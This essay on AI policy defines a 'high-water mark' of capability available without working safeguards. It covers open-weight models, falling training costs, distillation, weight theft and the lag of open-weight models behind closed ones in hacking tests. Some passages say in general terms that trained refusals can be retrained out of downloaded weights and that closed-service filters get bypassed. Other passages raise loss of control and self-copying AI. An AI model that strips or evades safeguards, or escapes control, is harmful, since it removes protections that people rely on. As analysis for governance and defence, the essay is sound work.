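# Frontier and high-water mark: how old AI models remain dangerous after newer ones are released

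## The leading edge and the level already within reach

People who work on AI governance mostly watch the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. The frontier advances when a laboratory builds a better model. For some risks, the high-water mark matters at least as much. This is the highest level of capability that a person can already obtain without any working safeguard in the way. It almost never falls, and it rises when a strong model becomes available to everybody or when somebody works out how to get more from a model that has been available for a year.

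The leading models at the turn of 2026 illustrate the difference. The testing company Artificial Analysis then ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 first on its index of general ability with 50 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The public could use all three only through services that the developers ran and supervised. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one score, gives it 151.6, above Opus 4.5 (149.9) and about two points below GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with margins of error that overlap heavily. In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a conference talk, a speaker from Artificial Analysis also rated Kimi K2.6 as comparable to Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2.

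By December 2026 the best downloadable model was clearly ahead of every model the public could use a year earlier, including GPT-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different scale, on which the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best downloadable one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. No publicly available closed model had reached 337 before September 2026, though Raschka points out that the laboratories may have had stronger models in private. GPT-5.2 itself did not change during that year, but it lost its place at the frontier, and a model with roughly its abilities became available to download.

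### Models, weights and safeguards

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Almost everything it can do is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the continuations come out well. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Training takes an enormous amount of computation, but copying the finished weights is no harder than copying any other very large file. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, change it and pass it on.

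The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer controls, and customers send in their requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, draws the line in the same place in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

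Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model before its weights were published. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying it on 23 October through Moonshot's own service, when the company had only promised to publish the weights by 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could have monitored requests, closed an account or withdrawn the model altogether. It still has these controls over its own service, but not over anyone who has a copy of the weights.

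"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open-source". *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open-source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. This is a real loss for scientists who want to reproduce a model, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to misuse one, because the weights are enough to run the model and train it further.

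Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor how customers behave and ban some of them. The filters, monitoring and bans run on the developer's machines, so they do not apply to a downloaded copy. A downloaded copy does include the trained refusals, which are part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can retrain them to remove the refusals.

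The definition of the high-water mark therefore refers to "working safeguards", so that it covers stolen weights and closed services whose filters somebody has learned to bypass, as well as open-weight models. A closed service counts for as long as the bypass works.

### "Frontier AI" as a policy term

The most influential early definition of frontier AI depended on a model's potential danger and had little to do with its rank. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group from think tanks, universities and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, applied the term to "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. (A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Their examples of such capabilities included letting a non-expert design and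 make a biological weapon, and evading human control. They left out narrow systems, such as a drug-discovery tool repurposed to find poisons, because they thought more specific rules would suit those better.

The models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have dangerous capabilities, and nobody could reliably predict which later ones would. Anderljung and colleagues therefore used a model's rank as a proxy. They suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art, and look for those, at first, among models trained with a very large amount of computation. They expected regulators to move beyond this approach once some systems had proved dangerous, because regulators could then identify other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance".

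Read literally, that definition always applies to a dangerous model, however old it is. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is frontier AI when it is released and still frontier AI five years later, when a hundred better models exist. The same group also warned that techniques discovered after release could change how risky a model is, and asked developers to repeat their risk assessments when that happened, so its work already contained most of the ideas needed to think about the high-water mark.

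Common usage has since shifted to defining frontier models by their rank among current models. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, defines them as the most advanced and capable models at a given time, and says that the membership therefore keeps changing. In May 2026 he counted seven, two of which, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4, have open weights. Statutes mostly draw the line by training computation, which has its own problems. Sexton does not think rules for frontier models are enough, because much weaker models can be used for scams, fake intimate images and other harms. But under his definition, unlike the one from 2023, a dangerous model stops counting as a frontier model once enough better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

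Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, and Nathan Sanders had earlier objected to the word "frontier" itself. Schneier and Sanders (2024), in *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, trace the phrase "frontier AI" back to 2018. They argue that the idea of land up for grabs served as a "permission structure" for conquest and exploitation in American history, and that AI companies now use it in a similar way. They compare gold miners in 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and staked private claims there, to AI developers who train on copyrighted material and hope the courts will not catch up. OpenAI also paid Kenyan workers little more than a dollar an hour to sort through horrifying text. Their fundamental objection is that frontiers seem to promise growth without harm, when in fact other people are harmed.

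Schneier and Sanders are complaining about who pays for the advance, and one can accept all of their complaint and still need a word for the most capable models. The complaint also applies to old models, though they do not mention this. If a published model remains usable for attacks as long as copies exist, then people who had no part in building it, such as hospitals and water companies, must also pay to defend against it long after the developer has moved on.

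### Defining the two quantities

Let M(t) be the set of all models that exist at time t, released or not, and let C(m) be the highest capability that model m has shown. The frontier is the maximum over the whole set:

F(t) = max C(m), over all m in M(t).

The high-water mark needs more ingredients, because it concerns what a particular actor can do. Let A(t) be the models that this actor can get without working safeguards. Let K(t) be the techniques known at time t for bringing more out of a model. These include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data; scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools, memory and a work loop; and simply spending more computation while the model runs. C(m, k) is what model m achieves with technique k, and B is the actor's budget. Then

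H(t) = max C(m, k), over all m in A(t) and k in K(t) with cost(m, k) ≤ B.

"High-water mark" is a descriptive term, not the name of a formal theory. It comes from the line a flood leaves on a wall, though the comparison is imperfect because a model that people have downloaded does not go away as floodwater does.

The high-water mark is the maximum over combinations of model and technique, so the newest model within reach does not always set it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an actor has $5,000 and can get two models. The newer one scores 50 without extra techniques, and the older, much smaller one scores 40. Making hundreds of attempts at each task would raise the newer model's score to 70 but cost $20,000. The same number of attempts would raise the older model's score to 60 and cost $2,000. This actor can afford only the older model's attempts, so their high-water mark is 60. An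 actor with $20,000 would have a mark of 70.

So the high-water mark depends on the user's budget, and it is higher for a criminal gang or an intelligence service than for a teenager with a gaming computer. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which rules out practically any machine with a single consumer graphics card, as the Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026) explains in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The teenager can download the model but can't run it on that computer. But people can also rent machines, or rent access to a model already running on somebody else's. Epoch AI lists several open-weight models under the names of hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together. A host can add its own monitoring, and where that works the hosted copy no longer counts towards H.

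There is no single high-water mark across abilities either. The scale Raschka used estimates general capability using item response theory, as Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* explains. This statistical method from educational testing uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate both how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. It allows comparison across years even when the tests change, but the resulting score averages over many different abilities.

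Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index that Willison cites, but thirteenth on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions with AI agents. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its predecessor, Kimi K3, was well below the newest closed models at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Anyone worried about a specific kind of attack needs the high-water mark for that ability, because the general score is a rough guide to it.

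H can exceed F, even though the models an actor can get are a subset of the models that exist, if people have tried harder to draw out the capabilities of those models than those of newer ones. F is based on what models have shown, so a developer who tests a new model half-heartedly will record less capability than it has.

### Why the mark rarely falls and can rise by itself

Suppose that every model within the actor's reach at date s is still within reach at a later date t, that nobody has forgotten the techniques, and that no combination of model and technique has become more expensive. Then the actor can still use at t every combination they could use at s. The maximum of a set cannot fall when the set only gains members, so H(t) ≥ H(s).

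H can rise even when no new model is released. If the actor learns a new technique k′, and some model m already on the list gives C(m, k′) > H within the actor's budget, then H rises to at least C(m, k′) that day. A fall in prices has the same effect, because it puts combinations within budget that the actor could not afford before.

A safety test at release measures C(m, k) only for the techniques that the testers knew and tried. This is tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can test again and tighten the filters if a new technique turns up. For an open-weight model, the test result is a lower bound on what people will eventually do with it, and nobody can recall the model if the bound proves too low. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner writes that one way her own, fairly hopeful strategy could fail is if somebody finds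 techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some idea of how much a finished model can still improve. It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Moonshot trained K3 by trial and reward across hundreds of fields and replaced some of its internal layers with ones that need less computation. By 问舟's account, its score on Agent Arena, which estimates a model's improvement over the average model, rose from +0.9% to +5.1%, and its reliability in running computer commands went from below average to the best of any open-weight model. Moonshot had a large company's resources and published a new set of weights, so this is not a pure case of the high-water mark rising without a release. But the base model was three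 months old and already public, and anybody with the money and skill could have attempted something similar.

The high-water mark, H, can fall if the conditions in the derivation fail. The weakest condition is the one about access. A closed model whose filter can be bypassed counts towards H only until the developer fixes the filter or retires the model, so the part of H that depends on bypassing closed services' filters constantly rises and falls. If a model's weights have been published, a download site can take the page down, but H falls only if the actor can no longer find a copy anywhere. That is hard to imagine for a model that thousands of people have saved, but easier to imagine for an obscure model or for stolen weights that a small group holds and loses.

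The high-water mark also depends on access to hardware. A 2.8-trillion-parameter model is useless to an actor who cannot get enough machines to run it. If chips became scarce, or if hosting companies turned certain customers away, cost(m, k) would rise and some combinations would no longer fit the budget. Limiting access to hardware seems to be the only way to lower the mark for models that have already spread, though it would also burden everyone who uses them for ordinary purposes, and it would affect small models less than big ones. Know-how can also disappear when the few people who know a technique stop working on it, but published code makes that rare.

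H alone cannot predict how much harm will follow, because it measures capability, and danger also depends on defences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If Firefox delivered its fixes within an hour, GLM-5.3 would be just as capable, but that particular attack would be nearly useless. Danger can also grow while H stays the same, if more of what people depend on comes to run on software that nobody maintains. The danger can therefore fall even though the high-water mark never does, and people who argue about old models are often disagreeing about defences without noticing it.

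### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

According to Aspen Digital, XBOW, a company that runs automated break-in tests on its clients' systems, said that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was not the next Mythos but would have been if it had come out six months earlier. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of the model's skill at hacking. Whether a model is "the next Mythos" depends on how it ranks against other models on a given date. A company with an unpatched server has reason to care whether a model can break in, regardless of its rank.

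Toner used this difference to distinguish two kinds of policy aim. A frontier target concerns the leading systems at any given time. Somebody who wants to know how fast the field is advancing towards human-level AI, for example, can look at only the largest and most expensive models. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A frontier target therefore follows F, while a fixed-capability target concerns whether H has crossed a particular line for the relevant kind of actor.

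Toner disagrees with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep dangerous AI from terrorists through chip controls, security for model weights and technical safeguards, an approach based on nuclear nonproliferation. She accepts their account of the threat but thinks they chose the wrong kind of target. Keeping a fixed capability out of everyone's hands gets harder each year because the capability gets cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, the regime would become more intrusive and less effective.

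Toner writes that export controls on chips are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build frontier training clusters, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Misuse by small groups falls mostly under fixed-capability targets. A terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist. Toner puts AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in this category. Rivalry between great powers depends more on the frontier, because it matters who is ahead.

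Loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop them, is harder to place. Toner sets it apart from her argument without assigning it to either target, and says she is much less confident that society could adapt to it as it has to other technologies. Most of it arguably belongs with the frontier. If the risk comes from systems more capable than people, the strongest systems will reach that point first, probably inside a laboratory and before any release. Unforeseen abilities, the first of three reasons Anderljung and colleagues give for regulating frontier models, also usually appear first in the most capable models, so that is where to look for them.

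But this holds only as a rule. A new technique could bring out an unforeseen ability in a model that has been public for two years, and the ability would then appear in thousands of places at once, with no developer in a position to respond. And if some definite level of skill turned out to be enough for a system to copy itself and keep itself running, we would need to know whether any freely available model had reached that level, which is a question about H.

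The two kinds of target also depend on each other. Frontier models' current capabilities are the best available forecast of what the high-water mark will later reach. Defenders have to prepare in the time between, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Its length depends a good deal on how quickly a capability becomes cheaper after someone first reaches it.

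## Why a capability becomes cheaper after it is first reached

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost about $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of why such prices fall and who benefits. The model assumes at first that people can use only the models they train themselves, which leaves out the quicker routes of downloading, theft and copying from other models. But it explains how the leading companies can stay ahead while everyone else keeps reaching capabilities the leaders already had.

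### Two effects of the same improvement

In the model, money buys computation and computation buys performance. If a developer spends i dollars on training, the number of arithmetic operations this pays for is

b = f_h(i),

where f_h depends on the price and speed of the hardware. The performance of the finished model is

p = f_a(b),

where f_a depends on how well the training algorithms use those operations. Together these give p = f_a(f_h(i)), and Pilz and colleagues call this whole relation between money and performance "compute efficiency". Both parts have improved quickly. The operations per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for the ImageNet result about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

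Each improvement shifts the curve that relates spending to performance. A developer can then reach the same performance for less money, which is the access effect, or get more performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. Both effects come from the same shift, so they occur together as long as everybody has the improvement.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that efficiency quadruples every year and that some capability X would cost $400 million to train today. A large company spends $100 million on each model, a smaller firm $1 million and a hobbyist $10,000. The company reaches X after one year, the firm after 4.3 years and the hobbyist after 7.6. But by the time the hobbyist gets there, the company's $100 million buys what would cost $4 trillion today, ten thousand times as much as X needs. In general, if the leader spends R times as much as a follower, and efficiency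 improves by a factor g each year, the follower reaches each level

log R / log g

years after the leader. With constant budgets this delay never changes. The leader keeps the lead, and the follower still gets to X.

In practice, leaders' budgets grow. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. As R grows, followers have to wait longer to match whatever the leaders reach next. A larger R does not delay them from matching a level the leaders have already reached, because the price of that level keeps falling at the rate g.

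### Who meets a dangerous capability first

If a dangerous ability requires high performance, the biggest spenders will normally reach it first. Pilz and colleagues add that abilities can appear rather suddenly as performance rises, so only one or two companies may have a new ability until efficiency improves again. They want companies to use that time to test for the danger and tell governments what they find.

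However, a developer can release a model without discovering everything it can do, and the public may find out first. Some dangerous abilities may also need very little computation. AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues think that similar biological tools could help develop a weapon. A group with a modest budget could build such a tool before any large company tries.

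The leader's advantage can also disappear. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further improvements barely raise the leaders' accuracy but still make the task cheaper for everyone else. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, and the followers catch up.

Secrecy slows the fall in cost for rival companies. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about the design of GPT-4 in 2023. An improvement that one company keeps secret produces both effects for that company alone.

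### What $100 million of training costs five years later

If a level of capability costs $100 million to train when first reached, and the total cost falls fourfold each year, it will cost $25 million after one year, $6.3 million after two, $1.6 million after three, $390,000 after four and about $98,000 after five. The fourfold rate is illustrative, but analysts have used nearly the same one. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model equal to 2024's best would cost about as much as a family car in 2029.

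The starting figure is realistic too. On the rough assumptions that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, often far less.

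In a more realistic calculation, hardware improvement is the easy part to estimate. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.35× a year, close to the 1.41× implied by doubling every two years.

Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6× a year for a fixed model size and fixed training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6×. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6×, with a range of 1× to 50× depending on the model family. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, gives a best guess of 10× and an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. The highest estimate, about 60×, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic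 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI.

Multiplying each of these by 1.35 for hardware gives very different prices for the same $100 million level:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Gain including hardware | Cost after five years | Time until the level costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 2.2× | $2.1 million | 9.0 years |
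| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 2.7× | $700,000 | 7.0 years |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 8.1× | $2,900 | 3.3 years |
| 10× (best guess of Epoch AI) | 13.5× | $220 | 2.7 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 81× | 3 cents | 1.6 years |

The figures of $220 and three cents for a frontier model are not serious forecasts, because nobody knows whether such rates can last five years. The sums also cover only the computation for the final training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. The last column depends less on the estimates. A budget of $100,000 is enough after about three years at the 6× and 10× rates, and after nine years even at the lowest rate.

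### Why the estimates disagree

Few developers reveal how much computation they use, so researchers have to estimate it. MIRI takes a level of ability, finds the models that each reached it with less computation than any before, and draws a line through them. The 60× figure is an average over lines for many levels, and it depends on subjective weights. Epoch AI warns that each line rests on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models alone would imply that the computation needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year.

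Epoch AI also doubts that better algorithms alone can explain its best guess of 10× a year. At that rate, training DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not that different. Better training data probably explains much of the gap. It would also explain why Gundlach's figure, which excludes improvements in data, is so low.

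The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older design and measured a gain of only about 8× at the performance level a modern model reaches with 10^15 operations. Extending the same curves to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000×, though this is a very long extrapolation from small experiments. Most of the gain came from two changes: the transformer, which is the design behind nearly all current language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Developers already use both, so neither can make today's best models cheaper to reproduce. A developer using only about 10^16 operations may have gained just 20× from ten years of better algorithms, less than the 32× from better hardware. The performance effect is therefore weaker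 for small developers than the simple model implies.

Progress may have accelerated since most of these estimates appeared. In November 2026 OpenAI published its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly its models predict unseen text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. gw (2026) objects in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so two years of research took effect at once and several larger training runs followed. Larger runs can lower the loss without making a given level of performance cheaper to reach.

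Anthropic's figures partly support gw. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in reply to OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279 between March 2023 and February 2025, and from 0.250 to 0.225 between April and November 2026, counting an unreleased model. The loss fell a little over twice as fast per year in the second period, well short of seven times as fast. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability.

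### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer can reach a capability much more cheaply through distillation, which means training a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" that already has the capability. In the original method, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next fragment of text. A company that sells access to its model usually returns only the text, so a rival sends the model many questions, discards the bad answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce the rest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls "distillation" an inaccurate word for this, but it is the usual one.

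DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training computation. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distill R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining computation than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on mathematics problems. Epoch AI expects only a severalfold reduction over a broad range of abilities, and doubts that this can make up for the roughly tenfold shortage of computation that many Chinese developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

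Distillation has an access effect but hardly any performance effect. It makes a level that the teacher has reached cheaper for others to reach, but it does not help the leader go beyond that level. Of the estimates above, somebody who wants to know how fast the high-water mark can follow the frontier should therefore probably give more weight to catch-up rates, like MIRI's, than to rates for the leaders. Catch-up rates usually count the student's computation and ignore the teacher's, which is right for a follower because somebody else has already paid to train the teacher.

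Distillation's contribution to recent open-weight models is uncertain. Olmo 3 was trained partly by distillation and beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements contributed. The better-known cases are accusations. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times what the models distilled from R1 needed. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has since accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

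The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds some support for this in K3's uneven results. K3 does well on general tests, but it averaged 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 76.2% for the leading American models. ExploitBench measures progress towards a working attack on part of the Chrome browser. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival collecting Claude's answers would have got few about hacking. The American models scored so high partly because the testers had switched those filters off.

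This evidence is circumstantial, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking. But if the explanation is right, a closed model's filters both block attackers and keep the dangerous skill out of the models that rivals distil from it. The second protection lasts only until a rival decides to train the skill directly.

### Copied methods and stolen weights

Research methods spread even when nobody copies a model's outputs. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, one laboratory jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done and repeated it. Just knowing that a result is possible helps others reproduce it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with little public information to go on. After OpenAI released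 o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed with their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Researchers also change employers and take their knowledge with them. But a company that learns a method still has to do a new training run, which may take three months, and usually has to find out for itself which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough.

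Developers with less computing power devise some of the useful methods. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Richer laboratories can adopt those methods too, and the ones that gave DeepSeek the largest gains work best at large scale.

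Anyone who steals a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training it. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to put more effort into alignment research and the security of its weights. A successful theft would immediately raise the thieves' high-water mark to the level of the stolen model, and everybody else's too if the thieves published it.

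### The cost of running a finished model

Once a model's weights are public, everyone but the developer pays only to run it, and running it has also become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance was falling by 5× to 10× a year. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while the chips' raw computing capacity grew only 2.6×.

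Memory is the main obstacle to running a model on a single chip. The model's weights have to fit in memory, and their total size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, which can cut its size from two bytes to half a byte. Even then, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each.

Smaller models fit easily. DeepSeek used R1 to train a family of students based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores below are the ones that Epoch AI gives for GPQA and for AIME, a mathematics competition for school students:

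| Model | Number of weights | Memory at half a byte per weight | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 336 GB | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 16 GB | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 7 GB | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 0.75 GB | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, with some room left for its working text. It scores about seven points lower on AIME and nine lower on GPQA than its teacher, which needs a rack-mounted server. Heavy quantization would lower its accuracy a little more. But these students date from January 2025 and people still have the files, so a gaming computer today can do at least as much as they can. A workstation card with 96 gigabytes can hold a model of about 150 billion weights.

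The change is larger over a longer period. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had 175 billion weights and cost at least $4.6 million to train. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Its weights take up about 10 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each.

However, today's best open-weight models may not soon fit on one gaming card with all their abilities. A model a hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro would have 28 billion weights, about the most such a card can comfortably hold. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model that much smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities, and small models are especially bad at recalling facts. The savings are much larger for someone who wants only one narrow skill, which may be all a particular attack requires.

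## How far open-weight models trail the leading closed models

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched, on one general index, the best closed model available to the public 64 days earlier. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and testers' estimates for the same model have differed by a factor of two or more.

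### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, a tester gives open and closed models the same tasks, takes the open-weight model's score and looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high. If the closed model came out on date t_c and the open-weight model's weights on date t_o, the lag is

L = t_o − t_c.

Raschka calculated the lag this way for several well-known releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

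After a release, the lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had reached 93 days. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the lag measured on release days. Epoch AI averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, comparing the best open-weight model each day with the record of past leaders, and found a lag of four months.

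Epoch AI used a lenient rule to decide when an open-weight model had caught up with an older leader. It recalculated every model's score many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5% of them. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

These figures all measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have reached now. Defenders would rather know when today's best closed capabilities will be free to download, but nobody can measure that until it happens. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, explains this difference and measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold, such as 40% on some test, and an open-weight model passing the same one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds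 in September 2024 and R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

### The British tests of July 2026

UK AISI ran the most detailed public study of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, comparing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. One part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and eight needed more than ten. Each model got five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

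At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The open-weight models also matched the same closed models when the institute ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

The other part of the study used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. The range the institute describes most fully, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven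 months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed by more than seven months on this range, although the institute's overall estimate is four to seven months.

In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. It concludes that the gap has narrowed but lists several limits. It made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' best performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It used few ranges, none with active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls halfway through a network, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track during a long task. The results also cover only hacking.

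The open-weight models were much cheaper to use than the closed models they matched:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attempt at a range | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
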